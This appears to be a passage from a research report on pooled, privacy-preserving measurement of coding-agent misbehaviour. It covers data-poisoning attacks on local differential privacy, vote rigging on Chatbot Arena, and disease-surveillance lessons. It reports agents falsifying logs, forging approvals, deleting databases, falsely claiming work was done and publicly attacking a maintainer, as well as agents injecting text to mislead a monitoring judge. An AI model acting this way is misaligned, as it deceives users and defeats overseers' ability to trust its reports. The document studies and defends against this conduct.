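| Local noise, ε = 0.1 | 11.5% | −8.5% | 10 points |

With central noise, inventing a rare behaviour is much easier than hiding one. An attacker would need as many fake users as real ones to halve the 1% rate with false "no" answers. With local noise at ε = 1, however, 84 fake users among the 10,000 would be enough.

Local noise also hides the attack. With central noise, the organiser would at least notice a jump from 1% to 2.0%, because it is ten times the sampling error. With local noise at ε = 0.1, even an estimate of 11.5% is only about one standard error from the true 1%.

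### Research on manipulating local reports

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that this weakness extends beyond randomised response. In any method for yes-or-no questions where each device adds its own noise and sends its report without further exchanges, m dishonest users out of n can shift the result by an amount of order m/(εn). If they lied about their data but otherwise followed the rules, they could shift it by only m/n. Local privacy requires each message to be almost independent of the user's data, so the aggregator has to magnify small differences between messages, including those an attacker creates.

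The ordinary error from local noise is of order 1/(ε√n), which equals the attacker's effect when m is about √n. That is 100 users out of 10,000, or 1,000 out of a million, so in a larger pool, a smaller share of dishonest users can cause as much error as the noise. When estimating a whole distribution over d answers, the attacker's effect grows by a further factor of about √d, or 10 for a question with 100 answers. Cheu, Smith and Ullman recommend checking that devices run the right software, or using shuffling or joint computation by several parties instead.

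In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2019) studied attackers who want to promote particular answers, such as a company that wants its app to look popular. When 5% of users were fake, their attack pushed ten chosen items into the top 15. They also tested two main defences on census data about people's home cities. The first rescales the estimated shares so that none is negative and they add up to 100%. The second looks for groups of users whose reports all support the same set of items.

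For one common method, the attack raised the combined share of ten cities by 158 percentage points, an impossible figure. Rescaling reduced the increase to 46 points, and detecting the fake users cut it to almost nothing. For another method, the attack still added 43 points with both defences in place.

Neither defence helps much with a yes-or-no count, because the estimated shares of yes and no already add up to 100% and a single bit contains no pattern that could reveal a fake user. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a better detector, which scored about 0.8 in most tests of the main attack, compared with 0.3 for the earlier detector. The score combines the share of fake users found with the share of flagged users who are fake, and a perfect detector scores 1. But according to the paper, this kind of detection does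 not apply when each user reports a single value.

Raising ε reduces the effect of each false yes, but this doesn't work for every statistic. *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (2022) describes attacks on averages and variances that are more effective when ε is large.

### Proving that a device followed the rules

Another approach is to make each device prove that it added its noise correctly. *Preventing Manipulation Attack in Local Differential Privacy using Verifiable Randomization Mechanism* (Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2021) describes an early method that lets the collector check this for every participant. A dishonest user can still look at the random result and send it only if it is favourable.

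Sun, Imola and He (2026) studied this trick, which they call selective dropout, in *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation*. In their protocol, the device first commits to its answer and a random number. The server then sends another random number, and the device must use both numbers to produce its report and prove that it did. The device can still go silent, but it can't try again for a better result. For several methods that handle many possible answers, this restriction reduces the attacker's worst-case effect by a factor of about the square root of the number of answers. The exchange took less than half a second per user.

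Sun and colleagues point out that yes-or-no randomised response is a difficult case. If the 100 fakes had to randomise honestly but sent only the reports that came out as yes, about 73 would report at ε = 1, and the estimate would be 2.2% instead of 2.6%. At ε = 0.1, it would be 6.5% instead of 11.5%. An earlier protocol, Verity, prevents selective dropout by encrypting the report so that even the user's own device can't read it. But for a yes-or-no question, the computation took more than 20 minutes each on the user's side and the server's.

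These proofs don't show that the original answer was true. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (Bontekoe, Asghar and Turkmen, 2024) solves this for devices such as electricity meters, where a trusted component can sign the raw reading. Its method takes less than two seconds on the user's device and 5–7 milliseconds per user on the server. An agent's transcript is harder to authenticate. The provider could sign the model's replies, but the test results come from the user's own computer. The proof would also have to cover everything the judge did, which involves far more computation than a random flip.

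A volunteer group can avoid most of these difficulties by not using local noise. With two servers, a range proof limits a fake device to one false yes. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi, 2026) describes a similar result using a shuffler in secure hardware. The shuffler adds the noise itself, so dishonest users can only lie about their own answers.

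Their design also protects honest users when others collude with the data collector. In an ordinary shuffled system with 600,000 users, ε can rise from 1 to 7.2 if 10% of them share their reports with the collector. Murakami and colleagues note that an organiser would struggle to estimate this percentage in advance. They cite estimates that 11–20% of users on the social network X are fake, and up to 43% during elections.

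### What happened at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is probably the closest example of a crowd measuring AI models. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns millions of votes into a ranking, which model companies use in their marketing.

Voting-based leaderboards hide the models' names, which is meant to stop people from voting for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that an attacker can recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy by choosing suitable prompts and counting words. In simulations with past votes, moving a leading model up or down one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took about 3,100 votes, but also 206,000 prompts, because the attacker had to wait for that model to appear. Without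 defences, the attacker's main cost would have been $440 to train the program that recognises the model.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker does not have to wait for the target model to appear in a vote. Chatbot Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank. By rigging every vote, Min and colleagues could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. A pool that publishes a separate rate for each agent does not have this weakness, because a false report about one agent leaves the others' rates unchanged.

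Both groups warned the site's operators in 2024 and ran their attacks only on copies of old votes. In January 2025, the operators knew of no real attempt to rig the ranking. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and the operators were adding logins and puzzles that are hard for bots.

A program can flag voters whose preferences differ from everyone else's, but an attacker can evade this by copying the public ranking in all votes that don't involve the target. The site could publish a slightly false ranking to catch attackers who copy it, but this would also mislead honest readers. Requiring logins makes fake accounts more expensive, but people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous.

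Companies had easier ways to influence the ranking than fake votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose which scores to make public. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, also discuss how producers can exploit the randomness in such rankings. If a company tests 27 equally good versions, the best score will on average be about two standard errors too high. Similarly, if it measures 27 agents on 10,000 users each, and all of them misreport their work to 1% of users, the lowest measured rate will be about 0.8%.

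Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. The site had retired 205 of 243 public models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the site, and they disclose this. They called for the site to publish every score, limit private versions, sample models fairly, retire them evenly and list those it removes.

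LMArena, the company behind the site, disputed parts of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that any provider could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that larger laboratories submitted more because they developed more.

Under its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena began listing retired models in June 2025 and promised to share all the votes behind the ranking from July, but it still let providers test several versions of a model before release. By April 2026, the site, now called Arena, required providers to confirm in writing that a model tested early was identical to the one they would release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

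A pooled programme should commit from the start to publishing every score, including those of agents it measures before release. It can't copy Arena's promise to share the raw votes, though, because individual reports are private.

### Why an open pool is easier to skew than Anthropic's studies

Anthropic considered whether someone might plant conversations to make a topic look more common in its usage studies. It classes this as a research-integrity concern, outside its privacy threat model. It considers such planting impractical because of obstacles such as random sampling and a secret time window, which it also cites against attempts to expose a user.

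Some of those reasons are weaker against skewing. Random sampling leaves proportions roughly unchanged, so if 1% of the traffic is fake, about 1% of the sample will be too. Planted conversations also don't need to form a tight cluster if the study only tallies answers to a multiple-choice question.

The volume of traffic is a much better protection. Suppose a study's window contains 250 million conversations and a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of them. To double the measured rate, an attacker would have to plant about 250,000 more conversations showing that behaviour. If the window lasted two weeks and the attacker had to cover half a year to be sure of including it, they would have to plant more than three million. Anthropic's conclusion therefore seems right for its own service, at least for common behaviours.

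In an open pool of 10,000 users, ten false reports would double a rate of 0.1%. The questions and dates are public, and nobody reviews the transcripts. An open volunteer pool therefore cannot rely on Anthropic's argument and needs some control over who joins.

### Making fake participants expensive

Each account can send only one report a week, so the cost of an attack is roughly the number of fake accounts needed times the price of an identity. Email addresses are almost free. Cao and colleagues cite black-market prices of 3 to 50 cents for a Google account with a verified phone number. At those prices, the 100 fakes in the example would cost $3 to $50.

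A credential that only one person can obtain would cost an attacker much more, and it need not reveal who sent a report. A registrar first checks that Ruth is a real person who has not already joined, perhaps through her university or a payment card. It then gives her device a blind signature, which is a signature on a number that the registrar can't see. Here is a toy version on a clock with 33 positions:

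1. Ruth's device picks a secret serial number, 5, and a random number, 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, or 7 on the clock, and sends the 7 to the registrar.
2. The registrar raises 7 to a power that only it knows, and returns the result, 28.
3. The device divides 28 by its random number and gets 14, which is the registrar's signature on the serial number 5.
4. The device later sends 5 and 14 with its report. Anyone can check the signature, because 14³ is 2,744, or 5 on the clock. The aggregator accepts each serial number only once.

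The registrar saw only a 7, which could have come from many other serial numbers, so it can't recognise Ruth's report even if it works with the aggregator. A real system uses numbers hundreds of digits long. Ruth's device also needs a new credential each week, or the repeated serial number would link her reports.

The identity check is the weak point. A strict check excludes people who lack the right documents or don't want to show them, which could make the pool less representative. An attacker can also pay real people to join. If the organiser later discovers that someone cheated, it can't remove that person's past reports because it doesn't know which ones are theirs.

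With device attestation, the maker of a phone or computer chip vouches that the device is genuine and runs the approved program. Each fake then needs a separate device or a way to break the protection. But many coding agents run on computers that their owners control completely, and some of those can't provide this guarantee. Attestation also doesn't show that the transcript is real, since someone could run the approved judge on an edited file.

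An invited panel stops attackers from joining at will. Suppose an attacker controls 1,000 of a provider's million accounts. If the organiser invites 10,000 accounts at random and everyone accepts, about ten fake accounts will get in. But if only 10% of honest users accept, the organiser has to invite about 100,000 accounts to fill the pool. These will include about 100 fake accounts, all of which will accept. Low acceptance therefore increases fraud as well as selection bias. A small panel whose members the organiser has met would be safer, but according to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, results from a known group may not carry over to ordinary use.

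### Checking the totals

The organiser can plant tests whose answers it knows. It could occasionally send each device an invented transcript and ask for the judge's verdict, which is not private because the transcript is not real. This would expose a broken judge or a device that always answers yes. But a careful cheat could answer the tests honestly and lie only about real sessions. The organiser can also check the servers by submitting a separate batch of 1,000 test reports, 50 of them yes answers. If the total is far from 50, a server has lost or changed some reports.

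Robust estimates limit how much a few bad reports can affect a result. Many discard extreme values, but yes-or-no reports have none to discard. The organiser could instead divide the 10,000 users into 20 equal groups according to how they joined, and publish the median of the groups' rates. If all 100 fakes came through one forum, that group's rate would be about 21%, but the median would stay close to 1%. If the fakes were spread evenly, every group's rate, and therefore the median, would rise to about 2%. The method can also hide a real problem that affects only one group, such as the employees of a company whose agents are badly configured.

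The easiest precaution is to publish how many false reports would overturn each finding. In the earlier comparison with central noise, 7,900 users had an old version of a model with a rate of 1% and 7,900 had a new version with a rate of 1.5%, a difference of about 40 users. Forty false yes reports about the old version would erase that difference, and about 12 would make it statistically insignificant. About 27 false reports could create a significant difference between two versions that behave identically.

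At 50 cents per identity, 12 false reports would cost $6. If each needed its own $300 phone, they would cost $3,600, which a large company could still easily afford. A finding that would take 2,000 false reports to overturn deserves much more trust than one that would take 12, even if the fakes are cheap. Counts of rare, severe events are the easiest to distort. In a pool of 10,000 users where four reports of deleted files would attract attention, four people could start a scare by filing false ones.

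### Providers that recognise participants

A provider could make its agent behave better for people it knows are in the study. Something similar happened with Llama 4, when visitors to the LMArena site rated a different model from the one Meta released to the public. In a statement quoted by Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised for human preference.

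Keeping the list of members secret helps, but the pool's software can reveal who they are. A provider receives most of what its agent reads, so a single listing of the programs on Ruth's computer could show that she has the pool's judge installed. The judge should therefore run where the agent can't see it, perhaps under a separate user account, and read only saved logs. It should add nothing to the agent's instructions.

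The organiser can also test whether the provider treats members differently from other users. New recruits often still have transcripts from before they joined, when the provider had no reason to single them out. Their devices could assess a session from the week before they joined, and the organiser could compare the resulting rate with that of existing members in the same week. Detecting a half-point difference would again take about 7,900 users in each group. People who join because their agent has just misled them would also raise the newcomers' rate, so the comparison is much more convincing if the organiser invites people at random.

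A provider can also improve its score for everyone without improving its agent much. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test with similar questions. If a pool publishes its judge, a provider could train an agent until the judge stops flagging it. The agent might learn to run the tests, or to phrase false claims so vaguely that a small judge misses them.

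The organiser should publish the definition but could keep a second judge private and run it on sessions that volunteers have shared. If the published judge's rate halves and the private judge's doesn't, the provider has probably trained its agent to satisfy the published judge. People should also read some of the sessions, since a change in wording could fool both judges.

### Agents that change the evidence

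A coding agent can often write to the same disk that holds its log, so it could alter the log. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the agent transcripts it evaluated. None of the defences against fake users helps with this, because the altered logs would come from the devices of honest users. If an agent removed the evidence from half the sessions in which it made a false claim, the pool would measure a true rate of 1% as 0.5%.

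The harness should therefore write the log somewhere the agent has no permission to change. It can also add a short code to each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous code, and send the latest code to another machine every few minutes. If someone edits an old entry, the codes will no longer match. Neither measure helps if the agent can fake a command's output before the harness records it. To catch that, the judge needs a second source, such as the operating system's own record of which programs ran. If the transcript shows a test run that the operating system never recorded, the device can report the session as "cannot tell" or count it as a separate kind of misbehaviour.

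An agent can also influence the judge without changing the log. It might write, "All checks have been independently verified," or tell the judge to answer no. The CLIOPATRA attack showed that instructions hidden in a conversation can work on the models that analyse it. A judge that can answer only yes, no or "cannot tell" can't leak a transcript this way, but it can still give the wrong answer. The organiser can measure the effect by adding such sentences to planted cases and checking how far the judge's sensitivity falls. Using ordinary software to search the log for test commands, as suggested earlier, would also leave the agent fewer ways to mislead the judge.

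## Watching for change over time: lessons from disease surveillance

Once an organiser can more or less trust the reports, they can compare totals from week to week. Health agencies have long done this with private records, watching for signs of trouble. A warning helps them most if it comes before anyone has confirmed the trouble.

A laboratory test can confirm flu, but the result takes time and many patients are never tested. *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)* describes how such delays led US institutions to build automated systems in the late 1990s. These systems count early signs of illness, such as emergency visits for fever, before diagnoses arrive, a method called syndromic surveillance. According to *Biosurveillance*, they estimate the usual pattern of visits and raise an alarm when it changes. A fever is weak evidence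 of what one patient has, but if twice as many people as usual seek care for fever in one city, something has probably changed there.

In a pooled count, the judge's flag is the signal to track, as fever is in disease surveillance. The flag has to be fairly reliable, because false flags make a change in the true rate harder to detect. The judge described earlier misses 20% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so if the true rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the flagged share would rise only from 1.08% to 1.16%.

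### Distribute pooled only daily totals

State and city health departments in the US wanted to see each other's flu trends but could not easily share patients' records. In 2006 the International Society for Disease Surveillance started a project called Distribute, in which each department did its own counting and the patients' records stayed where they were. Each department sent only two daily counts, one of all emergency visits and one of visits for flu-like symptoms, both broken down by age group and area (Olson, Paladini and colleagues, 2011, *Applying a New Model for Sharing Population Health Data*).

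Ten health departments took part between 2006 and 2009, and the data covered over 13% of US emergency visits. The trends closely matched other measures of flu. According to *Perceived usefulness of a distributed community-based syndromic surveillance system*, the project later grew to 43 departments, covering more than 35% of emergency visits, or over a million a week.

Distribute let each department keep its own definition of flu-like illness, because hospitals describe and code complaints differently. In a small trial, two departments swapped definitions and applied them to their own data. The local definition tracked laboratory-confirmed flu better. Even so, many departments made their definitions more similar after seeing each other's charts.

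The local counting carries over to agents almost unchanged, as does reporting the total number of visits along with the cases. The loose definitions carry over only in part. A company with an unusual coding agent could tune a judge to its own logs and watch its own trend, but adding up the answers or comparing two agents requires a single definition.

The departments could also use laboratory results to find out eventually which definition was better, but no laboratory test confirms that an agent misreported its work. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) points to cholesterol testing, where early measurements were so unreliable that populations could not be compared until the CDC, the US public health agency, gave over 500 laboratories a common reference method. The paper also acknowledges that an AI judge is the same kind of system as the AI it measures. If both tend to accept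 a confident tone as evidence, for example, the judge could miss the same false claims every week, and the flat chart would be falsely reassuring.

### BioSense and the fight over who sees the data

The CDC's own system, BioSense, began with central collection. Its first national data came from veterans' and military clinics in 2003, according to *Summary of data reported to CDC's national automated biosurveillance system, 2008*. The CDC also asked hospitals for data directly, bypassing state and local health departments, and sometimes misinterpreted what it received. *Views on increased federal access* (Schmit, Willis and colleagues, 2023) reports that this turned many public health professionals against the system. A redesign in 2010 gave the states more control but made it hard for the CDC to check the quality of the data or offer technical help. The current programme began in 2014 as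 an attempt to fix this, and 71% of US emergency departments now take part.

Under the current agreements, federal staff can see totals only for multi-state regions. If visits for some symptom rise in the region that includes Washington, Oregon and Alaska, staff can't tell whether there is one outbreak in Washington, an outbreak shared by two states, or two unrelated outbreaks. To find out, they have to ask every state in the region for access. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the White House obtained state data without following the agreed procedure, which strained relations further.

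Schmit and colleagues asked state and local epidemiologists what worried them about wider federal access. On a five-point scale of importance, their greatest concern was that federal officials would share data or take action without telling them (4.60), followed by misinterpretation (4.53). Their highest-rated remedy was involving state and local staff in the analysis (4.93).

A pool that published only one worldwide total would leave its organiser as helpless as those federal staff. The organiser should therefore decide in advance which breakdowns to collect, probably starting with the agent and its version, and allow for the extra users they require. Disease surveillance is a weaker guide to the politics, because a state can refuse access and bargain over terms, while a volunteer can only leave. Volunteers therefore need written limits from the start on which questions the pool can ask,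 preferably enforced by software.

### Google Flu Trends and the volunteers who report symptoms

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu levels from search queries, without using health records. Google compared 50 million common queries with past CDC figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness and built a model from the 45 queries that fitted best. The model could estimate the current level of flu a week or two before the CDC's figures came out.

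Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic. In the winter of 2012–13, it predicted more than twice the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC found. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They thought changes to Google's search engine, such as suggesting related searches, had probably led more people to look up flu terms. News about a bad flu season may also have led healthy people to search for flu. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

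A judge's flags could drift away from the real behaviour in the same way. If a new version of an agent ended every message with "all checks complete", a small judge might start flagging sessions in which nothing had gone wrong. Outsiders noticed Google's error because the CDC kept publishing its own figures. A pool has no such figures to check the flags against unless the organiser creates them, perhaps by having people read a fresh sample of volunteers' sessions every few months.

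Influenzanet and Flu Near You ask volunteers every week whether they have had symptoms such as fever or a cough. Influenzanet grew out of a Dutch and Belgian project from 2003, and Flu Near You started in the US in 2011. People who feel well also answer, so the organisers can work out what share of respondents had symptoms each week. They also hear from sick people who never see a doctor. These schemes are structured much like a weekly pool of agent users.

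People are more likely to join a disease surveillance scheme when they are already ill, so analysts often discard each volunteer's first answer. A pool of agent users would benefit from doing the same, since someone may join because an agent has just misled them. The main difference is that people know when they have a fever but may not know that their agent never ran the tests, so the judge has to detect this.

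### The Loss of Control Observatory

The nearest counterpart for AI is the Loss of Control Observatory, which searches the social network X for posts showing AI systems acting against people's wishes. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe its first results. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and they also count "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. The method has five steps:

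1. Software collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI along with either scheming or a reaction such as shock, and contained an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap model removed the posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post, including the text in any screenshots, and gave it a score from 0 to 9.
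4. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and did not come from experiments.
5. They merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

A post scores 2 if it makes a claim without evidence, and 3 if it has some evidence but an ordinary mistake would explain the behaviour just as well. To count, a post must score at least 5, which requires a clear transcript or screenshot of behaviour that scheming, or something like it, explains better than an ordinary mistake. A 7 should worry a sceptical expert, and a 9 requires unambiguous proof of serious, strategic and covert behaviour. The instructions require the model to choose the lower score when the choice is unclear.

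No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Other agents deleted databases, forged a user's approval or falsely claimed to have saved files. Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that incompetence could explain many of the worst cases.

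The count depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have left 182. To test the judge, two experts scored 52 posts, and the researchers compared nine models' scores with the experts' consensus, using a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Agreement was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and their consensus. The higher figure does not necessarily make Claude a better scorer than the experts, because an average of two people is easier to match than either person alone.

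The 52 posts were also far too few to measure how often the judge wrongly counts a harmless post. If it did so for one harmless post in 1,000, about 180 of the 895 would be harmless.

### A fivefold rise without a denominator

The observatory found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and that of negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. The increase in incidents is much too large to be due to chance, and people talking more about AI is unlikely to explain all of it.

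The fivefold rise still doesn't show that agents became more likely to misbehave. The number of incidents on X depends on how many sessions people have, how often the agent misbehaves in a session, how often the user notices, and how often that user posts about it. Suppose that sessions doubled, misbehaviour per session rose by 25%, and the rates of noticing and posting each rose by 40%. Since 2 × 1.25 × 1.4 × 1.4 is 4.9, the observatory would record about the same fivefold rise. If sessions had instead increased tenfold while the rates of noticing and posting stayed the same, a fivefold rise would mean that agents had become half as likely to misbehave.

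Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they lack this denominator, the number of sessions in which an agent could have schemed but did not. They list ten models and agent frameworks released during the five months, so use of agents may well have grown much faster than discussion of them. The observatory also can't show which model misbehaves most, because popular models attract more posts. And it detects covert behaviour only when the agent fails to keep it hidden.

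The later figures show how easily a count like this can mislead. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) likewise reports that incidents nearly doubled. But the observatory had already recorded a peak of 10.5 incidents a day in March. June averaged 5.3 a day and July 9.9, so July looks more like a return to the level of early spring than a new high.

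The 30 days to 7 August set a record, with 338 incidents, or 11.3 a day. If the March peak also covered 30 days, it amounted to about 315 incidents, and the difference of 23 could easily be due to chance. The drop before July and the rise in July are both too large to be chance, but nobody knows how much of either came from changes in agents' behaviour and how much from changes in what people posted. According to Eastern Eye, most of the year's cases came from software developers, and a growing proportion were more severe.

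News coverage can feed back into the counts. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to sort news stories about AI. In the entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, the monitor classified a story about the July figures as an AI incident itself.

Other catalogues give very different numbers. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists only 44 cases in total, because it includes only those in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. These catalogues are useful for learning what agents can do, and the observatory gives examples that a pool could turn into questions, but none of them can be used to calculate a rate.

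### Asking people to report problems

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a more organised alternative to searching social media, in which anyone who uses an AI system, or is affected by it, could report a bad experience to a dedicated body. That body would look for patterns across the reports and commit to acting on certain results. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

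Dai and colleagues use VAERS, the US system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines, as one of their models. A single report of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves little, since some people would have become ill anyway. The agencies that run VAERS investigate when reports of a particular problem after a particular vaccine rise above a baseline rate. Doctors were the first to notice heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, and a later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the extra risk was mainly among younger men. Dai and colleagues think that breaking down the reports by age and sex earlier would have revealed this sooner.

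Dai and colleagues give an example from AI, an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users and endorse dangerous ideas. Complaints spread on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week. The complaints spread easily because the flattery was funny to share and affected almost everyone. A fault that harms only a few people, in ways that are dull to read about, would probably never go viral, so Dai and colleagues want a channel that doesn't depend on complaints spreading this way.

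Such a scheme can reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, unlike a pool with fixed questions. Like the observatory, though, it covers only problems that people noticed and reported. Drug-safety agencies partly avoid this weakness by comparing reports with other reports. If deleted files make up 3% of complaints about one agent (30 of 1,000) but 1% of complaints about all the others (100 of 10,000), the threefold difference is a reason to look closer. The difference could also arise because the first agent's users have few other complaints.

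Who runs the scheme also matters. A provider knows how many sessions there were and can fix the fault, but it can also ignore the results. An outside body can apply pressure but knows little beyond what people report. A pool could help by measuring how common a problem is. If complaints about deleted files suddenly doubled, for example, the organiser could add a question about them and find out how many users had lost files.

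### Setting an alarm

The organiser of a pool knows how many people answered, and can therefore work out how much the total should vary by chance. Suppose again that a behaviour affects 100 of 10,000 users in a normal week. The standard deviation is about 10 users. A common rule is to raise an alarm at three standard deviations above normal, which here is about 130 users.

Privacy noise raises that line. If the organiser protects each user for a whole year by dividing the privacy budget equally among 52 weekly totals, the noise is about 74 users, as calculated earlier, and the line rises to about 323. The behaviour could then triple without reliably setting off the alarm. The table below compares this with two less noisy options.

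| Noise in each weekly total | Alarm line | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a rise from 100 to 150 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 users (a different 10,000 users each week) | 130 | About 10 years | 1 week |
| 30 users (Gaussian) | 195 | 14 years | 12 weeks |
| 74 users (Laplace) | 323 | Under 3 years | About a year |

Laplace noise also causes more false alarms at a threshold of three standard deviations, because it produces extreme values more often than a bell curve does. An organiser who relied on the usual textbook figure would expect a false alarm every 14 years but would get one about every three years.

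Watching more series produces more false alarms. A programme that tracks ten behaviours in 20 agents has 200 series. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm each week, there will be two a week on average, and people will soon stop taking them seriously. To get only one false alarm a year across all 200, the organiser would have to raise the alarm threshold from 2.3 standard deviations above normal to about 3.7, assuming bell-curve errors. This would still catch large jumps but miss more small ones. The organiser could instead treat a first alarm as provisional and announce it only if a second week, or a separate group of users, shows the same rise.

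### Adding up small rises

A line at 130 is a poor way to catch a small but lasting change. If the true rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, a typical week would have 110 cases, and it would take more than half a year on average for one week to cross the line. A cumulative-sum chart does much better because it remembers the previous weeks. Each week the organiser calculates

new sum = previous sum + this week's cases − 105

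and replaces any negative result with zero. The 105 lies halfway between the normal level of 100 and the level of 110 that the organiser wants to detect. In normal weeks, the sum therefore keeps falling back towards zero. After a rise it tends to climb, and the organiser raises an alarm when it passes 50.

| Week | Cases | Difference from 105 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | −7 | 0 |
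| 2 | 108 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 113 | 8 | 11 |
| 4 | 104 | −1 | 10 |
| 5 | 116 | 11 | 21 |
| 6 | 111 | 6 | 27 |
| 7 | 109 | 4 | 31 |
| 8 | 118 | 13 | 44 |
| 9 | 107 | 2 | 46 |
| 10 | 115 | 10 | 56 (alarm) |

No single week in this invented example comes near 130. With these settings, the chart would detect a rise to 110 after about ten weeks on average and raise a false alarm less than once a decade. It relies only on totals the organiser has already published, so it uses none of the privacy budget.

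The chart can't remove the noise, however. With Gaussian noise of 30 users, a chart designed the same way would signal within ten weeks only if cases rose to about 132.

### New releases and new judges

Both kinds of alarm depend on a known, stable normal level. Flu follows a roughly yearly cycle, so a health department can compare this January with the last five. For agents, the normal level may change with every release. Four of the ten releases that Shaffer Shane and colleagues list came out in November 2025, so even a sharp jump that month would have had several possible causes.

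The organiser should mark each release on the chart and start a new baseline for it. But after eight weeks, the estimated normal level would still typically be off by 3.5 cases. If it were 3.5 too low, the cumulative-sum chart would raise a false alarm about every 18 months instead of less than once a decade. If a provider releases a new version every two months, each baseline will be out of date almost as soon as the organiser has estimated it.

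Comparing users of the old and new versions in the same week is usually better, because news stories and holidays affect both groups and their effects mostly cancel out. People who update on the first day may use their agents differently from people who wait, so the comparison is much more reliable if the provider gives the new version to randomly chosen users. Providers also sometimes change a model without renaming it. The ChatGPT update of April 2025 came out quietly, so a device that recorded only the model's name would have grouped both versions together. An alarm on a date with no known release may therefore indicate an unannounced one.

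If the rates for 20 unrelated agents all rise in the same week, the judge is a more likely cause than the agents. The organiser can check this by running the judge on the same 1,000 shared transcripts every week, much as a laboratory retests a reference sample. If the flagged share changes, something in the judge's software or instructions has changed, and the organiser should correct that before looking for a cause in the agents. Old transcripts don't test how the judge handles a new agent, so the organiser still needs the flag checks and planted cases.

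### Who investigates when nobody holds the transcripts

When an emergency department reports more fevers than expected, a doctor can order tests. But the organiser of a pool has only a number and no transcripts, so investigating an unusual result requires going back to the devices.

The organiser should first rule out ordinary explanations, such as a wave of new members, a faulty server or a change in which agents people use. A follow-up question can then narrow down the cause. If the devices keep their transcripts for a few weeks, they can recheck the same sessions and report which of five kinds of false claim occurred. The organiser would need to have reserved part of the year's privacy budget for this. With ε = 0.2 in reserve and each user counted in only one category, the noise in each category would be about 7 users, which is small enough to show that 25 or 30 extra cases were mostly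 of one kind.

Researchers still have to read a few sessions. Each device has a record of whether it reported a yes, so it can prompt its owner to share that session, and the organiser learns only who agreed. Suppose the number of yes reports has risen from 100 to 130 and 10% of the users behind them agree to share. The researchers would get 13 sessions, of which about three would show the new problem. There is a 97% chance that at least one would show it, but three may not be enough to recognise a pattern.

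The provider can investigate more thoroughly because it has its own copy of many of the sessions and knows what it changed. But depending on the provider alone would be unwise. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI classed two of the incidents it revealed in October 2026 as critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

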